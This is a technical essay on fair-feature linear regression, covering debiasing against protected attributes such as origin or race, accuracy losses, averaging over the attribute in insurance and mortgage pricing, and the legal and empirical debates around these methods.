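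In general, rescaling multiplies a coefficient by the correlation between the fair feature and the original, so a feature that lost half of its variance gets a coefficient 29% smaller. Strong proxies move down a ranking of features by coefficient size, even though the association per year of education has not changed. Rescaling changes only the units, so the predictions stay the same unless the regression has a penalty.

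**Features that are not debiased.** Suppose that the employer's records include a score for the worker's postcode. Like education, it equals 0.6S plus a part with variance 0.64. The two features have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The score adds nothing to the prediction of pay once education and origin are known, so its coefficient in the full regression is zero. If the analyst debiases education but not the postcode score, the coefficient of the score becomes 1.57 and that of education falls from 2 to 1.21. Average predicted pay is then 1.89 higher for natives than for immigrants. Leaving a single proxy as it was is enough to change the coefficients of the debiased features and make the predictions depend on origin again.

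**Products of features.** An analyst may want to include the product of education and experience if experience is worth more to the better educated. Multiplying the two fair features does not give the fair version of this product. Within a group, the average of the product of the fair features is the covariance of education and experience in that group. If this covariance is larger among natives than among immigrants, the product has a higher average among natives and is therefore correlated with origin. Multiplying the original features first and then debiasing the product as a separate column preserves the equality. The same applies to squares.

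**Different slopes in different groups.** A full regression that includes origin only as an added column assumes that education has the same slope in both groups. If fitting each group separately would give different slopes, the full regression's education coefficient is a weighted average of them. The fair-feature coefficient is the same average, so neither regression gives the slope for either group.

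Ding shows that, for a yes-or-no feature, each group's weight is its share of the population times the variance of the feature within the group. Suppose there are equal numbers of natives and immigrants, and half of the natives and a tenth of the immigrants have a diploma. A diploma adds 3 to a native's pay and 1 to an immigrant's. The variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so the common coefficient is (0.25 × 3 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.34 = 2.47. The fair-feature regression adds 2.47 to an immigrant's predicted pay for a diploma because most of the information about diplomas comes from natives.

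**Partial debiasing.** He and colleagues let the user keep some of the part that the protected attribute predicts. Their fairness setting λ runs from 0, which gives the fair feature, to 1, which gives the original, and they note that the equality fails for any value other than 0. In the worked example, the partly debiased feature is U + 0.6λS, and its coefficient is

(1.28 + 1.32λ) / (0.64 + 0.36λ²)

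| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 2.43 | 2.66 | 2.69 | 2.6 |

The coefficient peaks at about 2.70, when λ is close to 0.68, rather than moving steadily from 2 to 2.6. As λ falls from 1, the groups' averages on the feature move closer together while their pay gap stays the same, so the slope between the groups becomes steeper. The differences between the groups also make up less of the feature's variance, so this slope gets less weight in the coefficient. At first the steepening has the larger effect, and the coefficient rises. Half-strength debiasing leaves the coefficient further from its full-regression value than no debiasing does.

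Debiasing by ridge regression unintentionally has the same effect. With one protected column, a ridge penalty that leaves a tenth of the covariance in the feature is equivalent to setting λ to 0.1, and the coefficient in the example becomes 2.19. The equality is also only approximate if the analyst debiases the features on one set of people and fits the regression on another, because the debiased features' correlation with S is then not exactly zero.

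Keeping S in the regression avoids the problem of partial debiasing. Subtracting any multiple of S from X then leaves the coefficient of X unchanged, because the coefficient of S adjusts to compensate (proving this is an exercise in Ding's textbook). But a regression that includes S uses origin directly to predict pay, which fair features are meant to prevent.

### What an equal coefficient means

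R is measured in the same units as X, but relative to the amount expected for the person's group. In the pay example, the fair coefficient is the difference in average pay associated with one more unit of education relative to the average for the worker's group. For two workers of the same origin, this is the ordinary comparison, because the group average is subtracted from both values and cancels. If the protected attribute is age, the regression line gives the expected amount for each age.

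If the regression also includes experience, the coefficient of education refers to the part of education that neither origin nor experience predicts. Corielli stresses that a coefficient in a multiple regression always refers to the part of a feature that the other variables don't predict. Adding a feature therefore changes a coefficient's meaning as well as its value, whether the features are fair or ordinary.

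The equality does not make the coefficient a causal effect. If more talented workers get more education and also earn more for reasons other than education, the coefficients of education in the full regression and the fair-feature regression both include the same amount of the reward for talent. Debiasing also does not correct for an employer rewarding a feature too highly within each group.

Two regressions with the same coefficient on education can still make different predictions. In terms of the original columns, the full regression predicts 2X + S, while the fair-feature regression predicts 2R = 2X − 1.2S, so their coefficients on origin have opposite signs. The −1.2 exactly offsets the groups' difference in average education, which makes their average predictions equal. For two workers who both have X = 1, the full regression predicts 3 for the native and 1 for the immigrant. The fair-feature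 regression predicts 0.8 for the native, whose education is only 0.4 above the average for natives, and 3.2 for the immigrant, whose education is 1.6 above the average for immigrants.

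## Applying the fair coefficients to the original features

The fair-feature regression predicts higher pay for an immigrant than for a native with the same education, which an employer may find hard to defend. One way to avoid this is to multiply the fair coefficients by the original features instead. In the worked example, the prediction becomes 2X, so two workers with X = 1 both have a prediction of 2, whatever their origin.

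Because the full regression has the same coefficients, the analyst can reach this prediction without computing fair features at all. It is enough to fit the full regression, Ŷ = 2X + S, and then give everyone the same value of S at prediction time. Pope and Sydnor proposed this method in 2011, building on work by Ross and Yinger (2002), according to Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*. They average the full model's predictions over all the values of S in the data:

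Ŷ(X) = [f(X, S₁) + f(X, S₂) + … + f(X, S_N)] / N

Here f is the full model, X is the person's own features, and S₁ to S_N are the protected attributes of the N people in the data. In a linear regression, this is the same as using the average value of S, which is zero in the example.

Any other common value moves all the predictions up or down together. In the pay example, treating everyone as a native gives 2X + 1. The ranking of workers and the gap between the groups stay the same, but predicted pay is too high by 1 on average. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) proposes both a "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, which averages over race, and a "minorities-as-whites" algorithm.

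### The gap that remains

| Method | Prediction | Gap between group averages | Needs S in training | Needs S at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 2X + S | 4.4 | yes | yes |
| Attribute-blind regression | 2.6X | 3.12 | no | no |
| Fair coefficients on original features | 2X | 2.4 | yes | no |
| Fair-feature regression | 2R | 0 | yes | yes |

Origin affects the full regression's predictions both directly and indirectly, through education. Its own coefficient adds 2 to the gap between the groups' average predictions, because S is +1 for natives and −1 for immigrants. Education adds another 2.4, because the groups' averages differ by 1.2 and the coefficient on education is 2. Predicting with 2X removes only the direct effect, so a gap of 2.4 remains.

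The attribute-blind regression has no direct route either, but its gap is 0.72 larger. Its education coefficient is 0.6 too high because education stands in for the missing origin column, and 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Yang and Dobbie call this a proxy effect. Tierny and colleagues use "indirect" for everything that passes through correlated features, which would be the whole 3.12, while writers on insurance usually use it only for the proxy effect.

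The prediction 2X differs from pay by S plus the noise. Its average squared error is 2 and the variance of pay is 8.4, so its R² is 0.762. The attribute-blind regression has an R² of 0.805. It must fit at least as well because least squares gives the best coefficient for predicting pay from education alone. The difference is the accuracy lost by preventing education from acting as a proxy for origin.

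Features that are only proxies for S get a coefficient of zero in the full regression, which includes S. For example, the postcode score from the previous section has a coefficient of 0.36 in an attribute-blind regression on education and the score, but zero in the full regression. It stays zero when everyone gets the same S.

Auditors use the same comparison to look for proxies. They fit a pricing model with and without race and measure how much the other coefficients change, as the education coefficient changes from 2.6 to 2 here. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes Colorado's insurance regulator as taking this approach. It also cites a precedent from 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission examined whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race and neighbourhood income in models of car-insurance claims.

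### "Discrimination-free" insurance prices

Insurance researchers arrived at the same method. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich with the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination. In a companion note, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, start from the best-estimate price μ(X, S), the expected claim given everything the insurer knows about a customer. Leaving S out gives what they call the unawareness price:

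μ(X) = sum over all groups s of μ(X, s) × P(S = s | X)

So a price computed without S is still an average over the groups, weighted by the customer's probability of belonging to each group given X. This is the proxy effect. In the pay example, the best linear guess of S from education is 0.6X, so 2X + S becomes 2.6X.

The discrimination-free price replaces P(S = s | X) with weights that are the same for every customer. The natural choice is each group's share of the customers, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), but an insurer may choose other weights to make premiums match claims on average. A linear model without interactions needs no such correction. But if education were worth more to natives, the full model might be 2X + S + XS. XS averages 0.6 in the data, and averaging over S removes it, so the average prediction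 would be 0.6 too low. Tenev suggests rescaling the predictions in such cases.

A price of this kind does not generally satisfy demographic parity, and Lindholm and colleagues doubt that it should. In their example, the expected claim equals one feature, X₁, and S adds nothing once X₁ is known, so they regard X₁ itself as the obvious non-discriminatory price. This price violates parity because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with S among the insurer's customers. The same price would satisfy parity at a competitor where the correlation was zero. They object that a parity requirement would therefore prevent one company from using a feature that another could use, and that European Commission guidelines explicitly permit the use of such a feature.

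They also overstate what parity requires when they conclude that it would force the first insurer to charge everyone the same. The example has a second feature, X₂, which is unrelated to X₁ and has a correlation of 0.9 with S. The price 0.988X₁ − 0.110X₂ is uncorrelated with S and, because all the variables are jointly normal, independent of it. Its correlation with X₁ is 0.994, so the insurer would lose very little accuracy. However, customers' prices would depend partly on X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims.

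### A test with mortgage decisions

Tenev tested the averaging method on about two million mortgage applications from 2018. The outcome was whether the lender denied the application, not whether the borrower repaid. To create a known bias, Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until that group's denial rate doubled. Tenev then trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, on the altered decisions and set its cut-off so that it denied 7.2% of applications, the same share as in the altered data.

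| | Denial rate, Hispanic or Latino | Denial rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |

Leaving ethnicity out left most of the added bias in place, because location, income and other features partly identify the group. Averaging removed more of it. Some of the remaining excess over 9.5% may come from the cut-off, since the original decisions denied only 6.5% of all applicants.

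Tenev measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen denied application as riskier than a randomly chosen approved one. Averaging had a slightly lower AUC than leaving ethnicity out when tested against the biased decisions (0.770 compared with 0.776), and almost the same AUC when tested against the original ones (0.785 and 0.784). Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is more accurate. But a lender that has only the biased records would see the apparent loss of accuracy without seeing that it disappears when the original decisions are used.

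The method works less well for small groups. Hispanic or Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample, so the average is close to the prediction for everyone else. Among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, lenders had denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of others. Averaging would base predictions for the minority applicants largely on the majority's record, and could lead lenders to deny people whom the full model would approve.

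How the bias entered the data also matters. In a second experiment, Tenev switched approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents, whoever the applicant was. When lenders discriminate purely by neighbourhood and the model includes neighbourhood, ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction, so its coefficient in a full linear regression would be zero and averaging over it would change nothing. Tenev therefore averaged over county as well, which removed much of the bias but also discarded any legitimate information in county. This approach works only if the analyst already suspects the right proxy.

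### Gillis's objection: unstable weights

Everything so far assumes that the full model separates the role of S from the role of X. Gillis (*Orthogonalizing Inputs*, 2024) argues that machine-learning models often fail to do this. "Orthogonalizing" here means training with the attribute and giving everyone the same value of it at prediction, not subtracting the attribute from the features. Gillis used the lasso to predict loan defaults in the German credit data and in US mortgage records collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Whether the lasso selected race or sex, and how much weight it gave them, varied between fitted models. When every borrower had the same value, the differences between the models led to meaningful differences in outcomes and in the gaps between groups.

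*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) describes a mortgage simulation of this kind in more detail. It has more than 40 variables, with 2,000 borrowers for training and another 2,000 for testing. The records cover applications but not repayment, so Gillis simulated defaults from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, scaled to published default rates. The size of any racial gap in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about real lending. The instability is a more general problem, since it requires only correlated features and a penalty.

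An extreme version of the pay example shows how it arises. Suppose natives and immigrants live in separate neighbourhoods, so that a neighbourhood column N is an exact copy of S. With the lasso penalty of 640 from the previous section, the coefficient of education is 1.8, and S and N share a total coefficient of 0.8. The squared error and the penalty are the same whichever column gets the 0.8. If S gets it, giving everyone the same S leaves 1.8X and a gap of 2.16. If N gets it, the prediction is 1.8X + 0.8N and the gap is 3.76. When N is only a near copy, small chance variations in the sample can determine which column gets the coefficient. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), an earlier summary of the mortgage work, reports that even small amounts of noise changed which variables the lasso selected.

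The analyst can prevent this failure by exempting S from the penalty. The lasso then puts all the shared weight on S, because a coefficient on N would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The lasso's choice among the remaining features can still vary from sample to sample, and the gap between groups varies with it.

Gillis also objects on conceptual grounds that a lasso fitted for prediction does not estimate how default depends on race, so one cannot isolate and neutralise its weight on race. This objection is weaker for ordinary least squares with a few features, where the coefficient of S has a definite meaning and a standard error, though a strong proxy for S makes that standard error large.

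### Group data and the law

The method is appealing in practice because employers and lenders never have to ask a new applicant about origin or race. They still need the attribute for the people in the training data. US mortgage lenders have it because HMDA requires them to ask. Many other companies do not, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes insurance regulators' growing interest in tests that use inferred race instead.

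Errors in the inferred attribute weaken the correction. Suppose the employer guesses origin and is wrong for a random 20% of each group. The full regression then gives education a coefficient of 2.44, and the gap after averaging is 2.93. The correction now removes only about a quarter of the proxy effect. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the related problem of attributes that insurers hold only in a privacy-protected form.

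American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually means intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. A model that requires S at prediction time invites a claim of disparate treatment, even if it is meant to help the disadvantaged group. Tenev says that using group membership as a predictor in lending is illegal. Fair-feature regression gives two applicants with identical finances different scores if their races differ, whereas predicting with 2X gives them the same score.

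Whether a company may use race in training is less settled, and Tenev declines to comment. Yang and Dobbie argue that their algorithms uphold the constitutional principle of equal protection because they treat nobody differently for belonging to a group. In their data from New York City's pretrial system, both algorithms substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms that exclude race. Prince and Schwarcz suggest in the *Iowa Law Review* that the law could require models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

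Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably see race-aware methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". In the cases they discuss, mainly on university admissions, courts increasingly reject any formal numerical weight for race, whatever its purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* replies that one should first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone, and apply the demanding rules on affirmative action only if it does. By that test, 2X seems easier to defend than 2R, because 2X doesn't use an applicant's own race in the calculation. It is unclear how strictly anyone will enforce these rules, since Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes efforts by the current US administration to dismantle fair-lending regulation.

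The European Union bars insurers from using gender in pricing, but the Commission's guidelines allow genuine risk factors correlated with gender. A price like 2X fits such a rule well.

Gillis thinks regulators should test a model's outcomes instead of its inputs, checking whether similarly situated borrowers get similar prices and whether a new model widens existing disparities. In Gillis's view, rules about inputs made sense when a loan officer considered a handful of facts, but with enough correlated data, no choice of inputs guarantees a non-discriminatory model. In the pay example, a regulator who checks only the inputs would approve 2X once it was clear that origin played no part in the prediction. A regulator who tests outcomes would also have to decide whether the difference in education justifies the remaining gap of 2.4.

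## How much accuracy linear regression loses, at full strength and in between

In the worked example, education has a coefficient of 2 in both the full regression and the fair-feature regression, but R² falls from 0.881 to 0.305. The drop of 0.576 equals the R² of a regression of pay on origin alone, and this equality holds in any dataset.

### Why the loss equals the R² of the attribute alone

The proof that the coefficients are equal rewrote the full regression in terms of R and S:

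Y = bR + (g + bd)S + e

The three terms on the right are at right angles to one another, so their variances add up to the variance of pay. In the example, b = 2 and g + bd = 2.2:

Var(Y) = Var(bR) + Var((g + bd)S) + Var(e)

8.4 = 2.56 + 4.84 + 1

The fair-feature regression accounts for the first term, a regression of pay on origin alone accounts for the second, and the full regression accounts for both. Dividing by Var(Y) gives

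R²_full = R²_fair + R²_S

0.881 = 0.305 + 0.576

With several features and protected attributes, weighted sums take the place of the single terms and nothing else changes.

| Regression | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.881 |
| Attribute-blind | 1.64 | 0.805 |
| Fair-feature | 5.84 | 0.305 |

When the protected attribute is a set of groups, R²_S is the share of the outcome's variance that lies between the groups. This share does not depend on the features, so an employer can calculate the loss from records of pay and origin before choosing any. Adding a useful feature later raises the R² of the full and fair-feature regressions by the same amount, so the loss does not change.

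He et al. say that accuracy inevitably drops because the solution is more constrained. No other linear method that guarantees zero correlation between its predictions and S fits the training data better. Any weighted sum of X and S is also a weighted sum of R and S, and it has zero correlation with S only if the S part is zero. That leaves the weighted sums of R, and least squares finds the best fit among them. Methods that cannot use S at prediction time, such as the covariance constraint of Zafar et al., choose from a smaller set, so they cannot do better.

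If the employer's existing model leaves out origin, the comparison is with the attribute-blind regression, and the loss is R²_S minus the R² that S would add to a regression that already contains X. In the example this is 0.576 − 0.076 = 0.500. The loss can also be negative. In the earlier case where natives earned 10 less than immigrants with the same education, the fair-feature regression has an R² of 0.142, while the attribute-blind regression has an R² of 0.056 because the effect of education and the pay gap offset each other.

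### Equal coefficients with very different losses

Changing the pay gap between equally educated natives and immigrants leaves the fair coefficient at 2 but has a large effect on the loss:

| Pay gap at the same education | Coefficient of R | R²_full | R²_fair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.305 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.976 | 0.061 | 0.915 |

An analyst who finds the same coefficients before and after debiasing therefore still doesn't know how much accuracy was lost. The first row shows that accuracy can fall even when the groups receive equal pay for equal education. Natives in the example have more education, which alone makes the groups' average pay differ by 2.4.

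Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, worry that removing all correlation with S may weaken features that help to predict the outcome. In linear regression, the features lose predictive power only between groups. The fair-feature prediction is the full regression's prediction with its group average replaced by the overall average, so the two regressions rank workers identically within each group. The whole loss in accuracy comes from predicting 2.2 less than the full regression for every native and 2.2 more for every immigrant.

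These two errors are equal only because the two groups are the same size. If natives make up 80% of the workforce and nothing else changes, the overall average is 0.88 below the natives' average pay and 3.52 above the immigrants'. Predictions are then much worse for the smaller group, with an average squared error of 13.39 for immigrants and 1.77 for natives. Overestimating a worker's pay may do no harm, but a lender that overestimates repayment for the smaller group could leave some of its members with debts they cannot pay.

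Whether the loss in accuracy is real also depends on whether the records are biased. Scutari and colleagues defend demographic parity for cases without reliable ground truth, because historical data often contain bias that a perfectly accurate model would carry into future decisions. In the pay example, one can measure accuracy against what workers would earn if the employer paid natives and immigrants with the same education equally, which is 2X plus the noise. By that standard, the full regression has an R² of 0.600 and the fair-feature regression 0.512, so the difference shrinks from 0.576 to 0.088. Some difference remains because the fair-feature regression also removes the part of pay that comes from the groups' different education.

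### What changes with new data

The identity is exact only for the people on whom the analyst fitted the regressions. For new people, the fair features are slightly correlated with S, because the analyst used a sample to estimate how much to subtract. Komiyama and colleagues note in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* that this correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the training data. Halving it therefore takes four times as many people. With 1,000 workers in the pay example, the estimate of d is typically off by about 0.025. The groups' average predictions in a large new population would then differ by about 0.1, compared with 4.4 in the full regression.

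The training data can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose there are 500 people and ten protected columns, none of which has any real relation to the outcome. The ten columns will still account for about 2% of the outcome's variance by chance, and the loss calculated from the identity will include this 2%. Those ten coefficients don't help predict outcomes for new people, so dropping them doesn't reduce accuracy and can even improve it slightly. An analyst with many protected categories and few people should therefore compare the two regressions on held-out data instead of using the identity to calculate the loss.

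### Three ways to set the strength

A loss of 0.576 may be more than an employer will accept. The following three methods let the user keep some dependence on the protected attribute, and each produces the fair-feature regression at its strictest setting.

In the mixing method of He and colleagues, λ runs from 0 for the fair feature to 1 for the original. As λ grows, the coefficient in the example rises and then falls, but R² rises steadily, from 0.305 at λ = 0 to 0.614 at λ = 0.5 and 0.805 at λ = 1. The drawback of λ is that the same value can leave different correlations between the predictions and origin. At λ = 0.5, that correlation is 0.35 here, but it would be only 0.05 if the correlation between education and origin were 0.1 instead of 0.6.

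Komiyama and colleagues let the user set the remaining dependence directly. Their prediction is αS + βR, and they look for the α and β with the smallest squared error, subject to a bound r on the share of the predictions' variance that comes from S:

Var(αS) / (Var(αS) + Var(βR)) ≤ r

With one protected column, this share is the squared correlation between the prediction and S. A bound of 0 gives the fair-feature regression, and a bound of 1 gives the full regression. In the example, the full regression's share is 4.84 / 7.4 = 0.654, so any bound above 0.654 has no effect.

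Scutari and colleagues meet the same bound by fitting αS + βR with a ridge penalty on α alone, which they increase until the share falls to r. Because R and S are at right angles, the coefficients of the fair features, β, keep their least-squares values at every r. In the example, α starts at 2.2 because it now also includes the 1.2 that comes from the groups' difference in education. With 1,000 workers, a penalty of c = 2,667 reduces α to 2.2 × 1,000 / 3,667 = 0.6, which lowers the share to 0.123.

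| r | λ with the same r | R² with the exact bound | Coefficient of R | R² with the ridge penalty | Coefficient of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.305 | 2 | 0.305 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.391 | 2.25 | 0.386 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.501 | 2.50 | 0.481 | 2 |
| 0.123 | 0.5 | 0.614 | 2.66 | 0.576 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.694 | 2.70 | 0.648 | 2 |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.805 | 2.60 | 0.762 | 2 |
| 0.50 | – | 0.860 | 2.38 | 0.838 | 2 |
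| 0.654 | – | 0.881 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 |

With a single feature and a single protected column, mixing with λ gives the same predictions as the exact bound, so the third and fourth columns apply to both. The mixing method stops at the attribute-blind regression, which it reaches at λ = 1, while the exact bound and the ridge method continue to the full regression. With several features, mixing no longer guarantees the best fit for the share it leaves. At r = 0.36, α is 1.2 and the ridge method predicts 1.2S + 2R, which equals 2X, the fair coefficient applied to the original feature.

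Accuracy improves most in the first steps away from complete fairness. Allowing S to explain 1% of the variance in the predictions raises R² from 0.305 to 0.391. But that 1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between S and the predictions, and a gap of 0.36 between the groups' average predictions. Accuracy rises much more evenly with the correlation than with its square.

### Why inflating the coefficients helps

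Scutari and colleagues find the behaviour of Komiyama's coefficients hard to explain intuitively. In their constructed example, the coefficients of the fair features rise above their least-squares values, level off at about r = 0.3 and then fall, until all coefficients stop changing at r = 0.85. Their explanation is that larger coefficients on the fair features increase the denominator of the share.

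In the pay example with r = 0.123, a coefficient of 2 on R limits α to 0.6. Raising the coefficient to 2.66 makes the predictions vary more within each group, so α can rise to 0.80 at the same r. Exaggerating the reward for education adds 0.28 to the average squared error, but the larger α removes 0.59. The error falls by 0.32 overall, which raises R² from 0.576 to 0.614.

In an unpenalised linear regression, there is even a formula for the best result. For a fixed division of variance between the S part and the R part, each part fits best as a multiple of its least-squares version. That leaves only two multipliers to choose, and the best choice gives

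R² = (√(r × R²_S) + √((1 − r) × R²_fair))²

for any r up to the full regression's own share. It also follows that the coefficients of all the fair features grow by a common factor, 1.33 in the example at r = 0.123. Their ranking and their ratios stay the same, so an analyst can still say that a year of education is worth twice as much as a year of experience, but not how much either is worth.

The exact bound looks better than the ridge penalty only because both are judged by a share of variance. Its inflated predictions have the same correlation with origin but a larger gap between the groups, 1.59 instead of 1.20. If the employer instead limits the gap in units of pay and allows 1.59 for both methods, the ridge method has an R² of 0.647, compared with 0.614 for the exact bound. With one protected column, the ridge method is the best linear method for a cap on the gap, because changing the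 coefficients of R cannot reduce the gap and would only make the fit worse. Capping the correlation suits an employer who wants predictions that reveal little about origin, while capping the gap suits one who wants to limit the difference in average predicted pay.

Matloff and Zhang object that the methods of Komiyama and Scutari use S even at prediction time. They propose leaving S out of the regression and adjusting a ridge penalty on the proxies' coefficients instead. The penalty shifts weight from the proxies to other features, so the method needs some features that aren't proxies. If education is the only feature, the penalty just reduces its coefficient. This narrows the gap, but the correlation between the predictions and origin stays at 0.6 however large the penalty.

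### Two meanings of R² for a shrunken regression

R² can be calculated from the squared error or from the variance of the predictions. The two calculations agree for ordinary least squares but not under a ridge penalty. In the example at r = 0.123, the ridge method has an R² of 0.576 when calculated from the squared error, but the variance of its predictions is only 0.348 of the variance of pay. The second figure understates the accuracy because predictions that are shrunk toward the mean vary less but can still be informative.

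This probably affects a published example. In *fairml*, which describes the software package for these methods, Scutari (2023) predicts the 1990 incomes of 4,908 people in the US National Longitudinal Survey, with gender, age and race as protected attributes. With the ridge method and r = 0.05, the software reports an R² of 0.234, and Scutari writes that removing or relaxing the bound would nearly double it. The bound has no effect above about r = 0.45, so the protected attributes account for about 45% of what the full regression explains.

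A rough calculation that treats the protected attributes as a single column fits these figures only if 0.234 is a ratio of variances. In that case, the full regression's R² is about 0.40, and R² by the squared-error definition would be about 0.30 at r = 0.05 and about 0.22 at r = 0. With a bound of 5%, R² would then be about a quarter lower than the full regression's, rather than two-fifths lower as the reported figures suggest.

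### Experiments on real data

Komiyama and colleagues tested their method on four datasets: crime rates in American communities, reoffending in COMPAS, incomes in the National Longitudinal Survey, and the grades of American law students. They trained on three fifths of each dataset, chose settings on another fifth and measured errors on the rest. In all four, errors were clearly larger when the bound was tighter. They also tried a non-linear version, which was no better for crime rates and incomes but clearly better for reoffending and grades. So other models can exceed the R² of a linear regression under the same kind of bound. Because the first step used ridge regression, it did not completely debias the features.

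Scutari and colleagues corrected this step and compared the two methods on the same four sources and the German credit data. They tried bounds of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. For each bound, they ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times, using the same divisions of the data for both methods. Each run split the data into ten parts and tested on each part a model fitted to the other nine. The share of variance due to S in the held-out predictions matched the bound, so the control over fairness carried over to new people.

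At r = 0 the two methods fit the same regression and had the same error. At every other bound, the ridge method had smaller held-out errors, although the difference was negligible for crime rates and German credit. The ridge method also had smaller errors on the training data for incomes, grades and German credit at every r above 0, and for COMPAS at every r above 0.05, so overfitting by the other method doesn't alone explain the difference in these cases.

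That second result cannot be right if Komiyama's method worked as intended. The ridge method's solution satisfies the bound, so it is one of the candidates that Komiyama's method searches for the best fit. An exact solver would return it or a solution with a smaller training error, as it does in the pay example. The experiment therefore shows that either the solver missed the optimum or the two programs were solving different problems.

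Scutari and colleagues argue instead that the assumptions behind the "provably-optimal" method fail in practice, and give two reasons. The first is that the proof, in *Successive Lagrangian Relaxation Algorithm for Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization* (Yamada and Takeda, 2017), assumes an active bound, meaning one that excludes the full, unconstrained regression. They say that the bound is inactive whenever the full regression's share is at least r. This is backwards, because a bound excludes the full regression exactly when that regression's share is larger than r. Their own algorithm uses the correct condition.

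The argument still fails after the slip is corrected. Yamada and Takeda call the assumption weak because, if the unconstrained solution satisfies the bound, it is the best solution, and anyone can check whether it does. If it does, both methods would return the full regression, and there would be no difference between them to explain.

The second reason is more convincing. In four of the datasets, some combination of the protected columns had almost no variance, so the columns were nearly redundant. The exception was the crime data, where the ridge method had no advantage on the training data. Near-redundancy does not change the best possible fit, which depends only on what the protected columns predict together. But it can make a numerical solver fail, and this problem is already delicate to solve because the set of acceptable solutions is not convex, so the average of two acceptable solutions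 may be unacceptable. In the pay example, 0.6S + 2R and 0.6S − 2R both have a share of 0.123, while their average, 0.6S, depends only on origin. Komiyama and colleagues avoid this difficulty by solving a convex problem with the same optimum.

Differences in the software support the explanation that the solver is responsible, rather than the theory. Komiyama and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver. Scutari's package instead uses cccp (in *R/nclm.R*) and only issues a warning if the solution is "suboptimal". In an example with the income data, Scutari reports a share of 0.04984 for this method against a bound of 0.05, although an exact solution would normally reach the bound. This shortfall is too small to reduce accuracy much, and the published experiments may have used different code.

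The held-out comparisons used the same solver, so they do not show that a ridge penalty predicts better than a correctly solved bound. Computing R²_S and R²_fair for each dataset and comparing the solver's training R² with the formula above would settle the question. The ridge method has two other advantages that do not depend on these experiments. It keeps the coefficients of the fair features fixed, and it only has to search numerically for a single penalty.

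### Estimating the trade-off from limited data

A curve of accuracy against fairness is an estimate, and it can mislead when the data cover few people. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* uses the same kind of bound when there are more features than people. Least squares has no unique solution in that case, so the method also selects features. Because of the bound, it tends to select those that predict the outcome while revealing less about the group.

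In *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) study how to learn the whole trade-off curve between fairness and accuracy when only a few features matter. They measure fairness by demographic parity, using the distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. They assume that the features follow normal distributions that differ between the groups only in their averages, so this distance reduces to the square of half the gap between the groups' average predictions.

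Adding a lasso penalty to a weighted sum of error and unfairness can fail, because a compromise between the two goals may need many non-zero coefficients even if the outcome depends on only a few features. For example, an equation without S can offset a group difference in education by putting small weights on dozens of other features. Wegel and colleagues prove that the approach fails in a related problem, where one equation has to predict the outcome in two populations. The error of the penalised estimate grows in proportion to the total number of features, even though the outcome in each population depends on a single feature.

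The solution is to first estimate the simple quantities separately, including the few coefficients that predict the outcome and the groups' average features, and then compute the compromise from them. Calculating the groups' averages and the fair features doesn't require the outcome, so the analyst can also use data on people whose outcome is unknown. For example, an employer who knows the education and origin of 10,000 applicants but the pay of only 500 workers can use all of the records to estimate how much to subtract, provided the applicants and workers come from similar populations.

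*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines fairness differently, as a small difference between two groups' average squared errors. A regression can be perfectly fair by this definition and unfair by the other. In the pay example with equally large groups, the full, attribute-blind and fair-feature regressions each have the same average squared error in both groups, but their gaps in average predicted pay are 4.4, 3.12 and 0.

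The setting is a single linear equation that has to serve two groups whose features relate to the outcome differently. The user decides how much weight to give each group's error. With limited data, the fitted equation misses the chosen compromise, and one group's error may rise while the other's falls, even if the weighted total hardly changes. The difference between the intended and actual errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, whatever weights the user chooses.

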